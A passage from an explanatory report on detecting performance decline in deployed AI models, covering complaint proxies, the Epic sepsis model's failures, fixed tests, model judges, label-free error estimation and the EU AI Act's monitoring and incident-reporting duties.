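Companies can also count events that often accompany errors, such as complaints, decisions reversed on appeal, or code that programmers later remove. These proxies cost little and cover every case, but they track the error rate only if people notice and report a constant share of the errors. If 2% of answers are wrong and one affected user in ten complains, 0.2% of answers draw complaints. If the error rate doubles to 4% but only one affected user in twenty notices and complains, the complaint rate is still 0.2%. Users are likely to miss a language model's false statements when they are fluently written.

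People can notice a model's failure quickly when it produces many false alarms. The software company Epic sells a widely used hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts at 24 US hospitals as the pandemic began. Alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The increase alone doesn't prove that accuracy fell, since the remaining patients were probably sicker. But *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital judged many of the model's alerts spurious and switched it off in April 2020. Michigan had confirmed its first COVID-19 cases in March, so the problem lasted weeks at most.

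The same model also missed cases, a weakness that took longer to come to light. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against Michigan hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. By the time they published this in June 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using the model. Missed cases are harder to notice than excess alerts, which annoy staff, because nobody complains about an alert they never received. Nguyen and colleagues cite a commentary on the model's shortcomings when they argue for monitors that warn users when performance drops.

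### Fixed tests and model judges

A company can write a set of tasks with known answers and run the system on them every day. This detects changes in the system itself, for example after a supplier updates the underlying model or somebody edits its instructions. Because the tasks stay the same, even small changes stand out.

A fixed test set can't detect a change in the world. EDF's unadapted load model would have scored as well on pre-lockdown test data in April 2020 as it did before the lockdown. The test's answers can also go out of date, and a language model may have been trained on the tasks or may identify them as a test. New tasks drawn from recent use avoid some of these problems, but someone has to work out the correct answers.

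A second model can act as judge and check every case. Let $p$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of errors that the judge flags and $f$ the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports an error rate of

$$
ps+(1-p)f .
$$

If the judge flags 80% of wrong answers ($s$) and 5% of correct ones ($f$), a true error rate of 2% appears as 6.5%, and a true rate of 4% appears as 8.0%. Detecting the doubling then takes about 1,800 judged cases, compared with 390 for a perfect judge. The larger sample is no obstacle when judging takes little time or money.

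The judge's accuracy can change too. If a new kind of question doubles the error rate and the judge now catches only 40% of errors, the reported rate is 6.4%, which hides the doubling. A judge trained on data similar to the system's is especially likely to have the same gaps. If the judge instead starts wrongly flagging 6.5% of correct answers, the reported rate rises to 8.0% even though the system is no less accurate.

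People therefore have to keep checking a random sample of the judge's verdicts. They can measure how far off the judge is on that sample and correct the judge's overall figure by the same amount. This needs fewer human checks than an audit without the judge if the judge is good, and it remains valid if the judge gets worse, although the estimate becomes less precise.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

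Some methods estimate a model's error rate on new cases without labels for those cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses a classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of labelled test cases. The method finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 0.7. If 18% of new, unlabelled cases fall below 0.7, it predicts an error rate of 18%. Its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on a range of image and language datasets.

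Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. An invented sepsis test shows why. Normally, 10% of patients have sepsis. The test is positive for 90% of them and for 10% of everyone else, so 18% of all patients test positive. A model that simply follows the test is wrong 10% of the time. Then, one month, 34% of patients test positive. At least three explanations fit:

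| What changed | Patients with sepsis | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| More patients have sepsis, and the test works as before | 30% | 10% |
| More patients test positive, and half of the positives still have sepsis | 18% | 18% |
| Another infection turns the test positive | 10% | 26% |

The unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, so any method that gives the right error rate for one must give the wrong rate for the others, unless somebody knows what kind of change has happened. Such estimates can still be useful, but the proof means that their accuracy on past shifts does not guarantee accuracy on a new one.

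Amoukou and colleagues trained a second model to predict how wrong the first would be on each case. In the main tests, these error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but the method needs them only to separate cases with large errors from the rest. It uses labelled data to choose a cut-off for predicted error, then tracks the share of new cases above it and raises an alarm when that share has clearly risen.

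The tests used thousands of artificial shifts, made by removing part of the training data and reintroducing similar cases later. They also used US census data, with a model trained in each state on 2014 records and applied to other states and years. The alternative in the table tracks the average predicted error.

| Data | What the monitor tracks | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
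|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Share of high-error cases | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Share of high-error cases | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

The census result is more relevant to deployed systems because nobody designed those shifts. The better method's alarms were nearly always right and came about 430 cases after the shift on average, but the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts. If half of all shifts were harmful, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability of harm only from 50% to about 34%.

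The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the method does not start wrongly flagging a larger share of the cases with small errors. Even if that holds, the method can miss a concept shift completely, because its error estimator, like any input check, receives only the inputs.

D3M, the disagreement monitor by Nguyen and colleagues, is practical for hospitals because it doesn't need the patient records used for training once the model is in use. Its results on small samples vary widely, though. On the heart disease records, it detected 38% of harmful shifts with 10 patients but 25% with 20. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospital staff review its alerts and decide whether to investigate or retrain. Used this way, D3M helps staff decide when to collect labels, which is probably the best use for all of these estimates.

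### What European law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. AI Act Explorer's *Chapter IX* defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72 sets no sample size, error rate or deadline for detecting a decline in performance.

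It is not entirely clear when Article 72 starts to apply. It falls under the Act's general date of application, August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

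The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring duty as already in force for many Annex I products, a year earlier than first planned. But the postponement does cover the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The postponement also covers the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, and the duty of organisations that use a system to monitor it and inform the provider. Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

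Providers also have little guidance so far. The original Act required the European Commission to prescribe a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Union has replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

Random audits can hardly measure rare, severe failures, but Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers to report serious incidents. AI Act Explorer lists these as deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. Such reports can reveal a failure without an audit, but only if somebody connects the harm to the AI system.

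Many older systems will be exempt from both duties. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Changed conditions alone do not bring other systems under the Act, though they can make a model inaccurate, as the lockdown did with EDF's unadapted load model.
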